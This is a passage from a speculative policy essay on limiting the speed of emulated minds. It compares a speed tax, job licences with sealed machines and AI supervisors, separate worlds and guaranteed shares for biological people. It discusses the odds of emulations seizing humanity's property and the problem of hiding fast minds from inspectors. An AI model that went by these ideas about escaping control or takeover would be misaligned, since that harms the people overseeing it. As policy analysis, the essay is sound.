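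Mixing does not guarantee peace between groups. Hutu and Tutsi people in Rwanda lived on the same hills, spoke the same language and often married one another, but this did not prevent the genocide of 1994. Separation may also be a result of earlier fighting. Still, shared work and friendships give people something to lose in a conflict, and emulated people would start out with relatives who are biological.

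Integration is also a better argument for a speed limit than Hanson's article suggests. An emulated person running at 1,000 times biological speed would experience a one-minute wait for a reply as about 17 hours, and few friendships would survive that. If peace depends on fast and slow people working and eating together, the fast ones have to slow down for much of the day. But if emulated people hated the limit, it could harm peace more than the time together could help it.

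Hanson later expressed the hope that biological people could become the retirees of the new world, protected because emulated people would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that if each generation of emulated people had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent. This follows if a calendar year contains about 100 generations (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). At biological speed, with a new generation every 25 years, the chance over an 80-year life would be under 2 per cent. Caplan's figure holds only if the risk never falls, but respect for property might become a habit over a hundred generations.

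### Taxing speed or copies

A tax would let people choose whether speed was worth the price. The rate would have to rise with speed, because a lived year takes about as much computing at any speed, and a flat tax on computing would not discourage speed in particular. Suppose computing costs $1 per lived hour, and the tax adds one cent per lived hour for each multiple of biological speed above the first. Someone at ten times biological speed pays an extra 9 cents per lived hour, and someone at 1,000 times pays an extra $9.99. A lived year then costs about $96,000 at 1,000 times biological speed, compared with $8,760 at biological speed.

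Such a tax would persuade many novelists to slow down, but it would hardly deter a trader who expected to make millions or a group planning a coup. A tax would therefore work well for raising money and reducing crowding, but would do little to prevent rare disasters.

The government would also have to decide who should receive the money. Hanson and Hughes argued about this at length. Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor, and Hanson asked how he would decide who was poor. A thousand copies who earn $12,000 each are individually poorer than a biological pensioner with $40,000, but as a family they earn $12 million together. Because copies would soon become different people, Hanson leaned towards counting them separately, which would make them poorer than the pensioner.

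### Licences for fast work

A government could instead forbid high speeds in general and license them for particular jobs. During an epidemic, a vaccine designer running at 1,000 times biological speed could do eight years of thinking in three days. The licence could require the work to be done on a sealed machine, with fast AI supervisors and a narrow channel for results. Most of the danger from fast people comes from what they can do to others, so someone who can send out only one short report a day is far less dangerous than someone with access to the stock market.

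Licensing people to run fast would preserve much of the benefit of speed, but it would give whoever issued the licences a great deal of power. Governments would be tempted to license their own strategists first and to refuse their critics. A public register of licences and a right of appeal would help, though military licences would probably be secret. Licensing would also do nothing for people who wanted to run fast simply to live longer lives.

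### Separate worlds

*A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, a speculative essay from 2025, describes a permanent separation between enhanced and unenhanced people. Under its "Exodus Accord", Earth belongs to the unenhanced, and public life there runs "at human clock speed". Medical treatment may restore abilities but not raise them above the human range, and nobody may extend their thinking beyond their own skull. Anyone who wants to exceed these limits can leave on a spaceship. The essay is mainly about people who connect their brains to machines, but Clark, in *Import AI 427*, reads the choice as including uploading.

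The essay argues that even very kind enhanced people would end up treating everyone else as wards. This is a reasonable worry, and a separate world would let fast people live at full speed without constantly waiting. But in the story, a well-behaved superintelligence proposes and enforces the accord, and the separation would be much harder to maintain without one.

It would also give fast people most of the universe's resources. Bostrom and Shulman warn that nearly all future resources lie in space, and that a society with access to them could quickly outgrow any society without it. Instead of a few fast neighbours, biological people would face a distant civilisation that they could neither inspect nor resist. A zone on Earth would avoid this, but would create the kind of separation that Hanson thought led to war.

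A participant in the same debate suggested that a friendly AI could keep uploads and biological people in separate regions. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, for example if a region is violating human rights. Somebody would have to decide when to intervene, and Hughes wanted that authority to be accountable. If uploads ran at 1,000 times biological speed, a victim in their region would suffer for nearly three years during each day the authority spent deliberating.

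### Guaranteed property for biological people

The least restrictive alternative is to let emulated people run as fast as they like while making sure that biological people own part of the economy. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people would grow richer even as their wages fell, provided they owned shares in the companies that profited. Shares worth $10,000 that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would be worth about $41 million after a year. But people without shares would get none of these gains, so a government would have to distribute shares before the growth began. Hughes said he would welcome giving mutual fund shares to everybody in the world.

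Property rights would be safer for biological people than a promise of welfare, because a law that protects everyone's shares is harder to abolish than a pension for one group. Hanson thought biological people would have a weaker claim to help if they refused to become emulated people, who are cheaper to support, and Hughes believed something similar about people who turn down enhancements. Fast emulated taxpayers might come to agree. But they would still have reason to respect property rights because, as *Shulman On Superorgs* points out, they would need those rights to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other people's copies.

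But shares would not slow politics down or give biological people any part in running the economy that supported them.

| Alternative | What it protects best | Main cost | What officials would still have to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on speed or copies | Public budgets | Dangerous people can pay it | Every person's speed and number of copies |
| Licences for fast work | The benefits of urgent research | Power for whoever issues licences | Licensed machines, and any unlicensed ones |
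| Separate zones or worlds | Everyday life at human speed | Broken families, and a possible rival power | The border, and abuse on the far side |
| Guaranteed property | Biological people's income | Little protection against loss of power | Ownership records |

Only guaranteed property avoids the need to find and measure fast people. The other three would need much of the same enforcement as a speed limit, because an operator who can hide someone from an inspector can also hide them from a tax collector.
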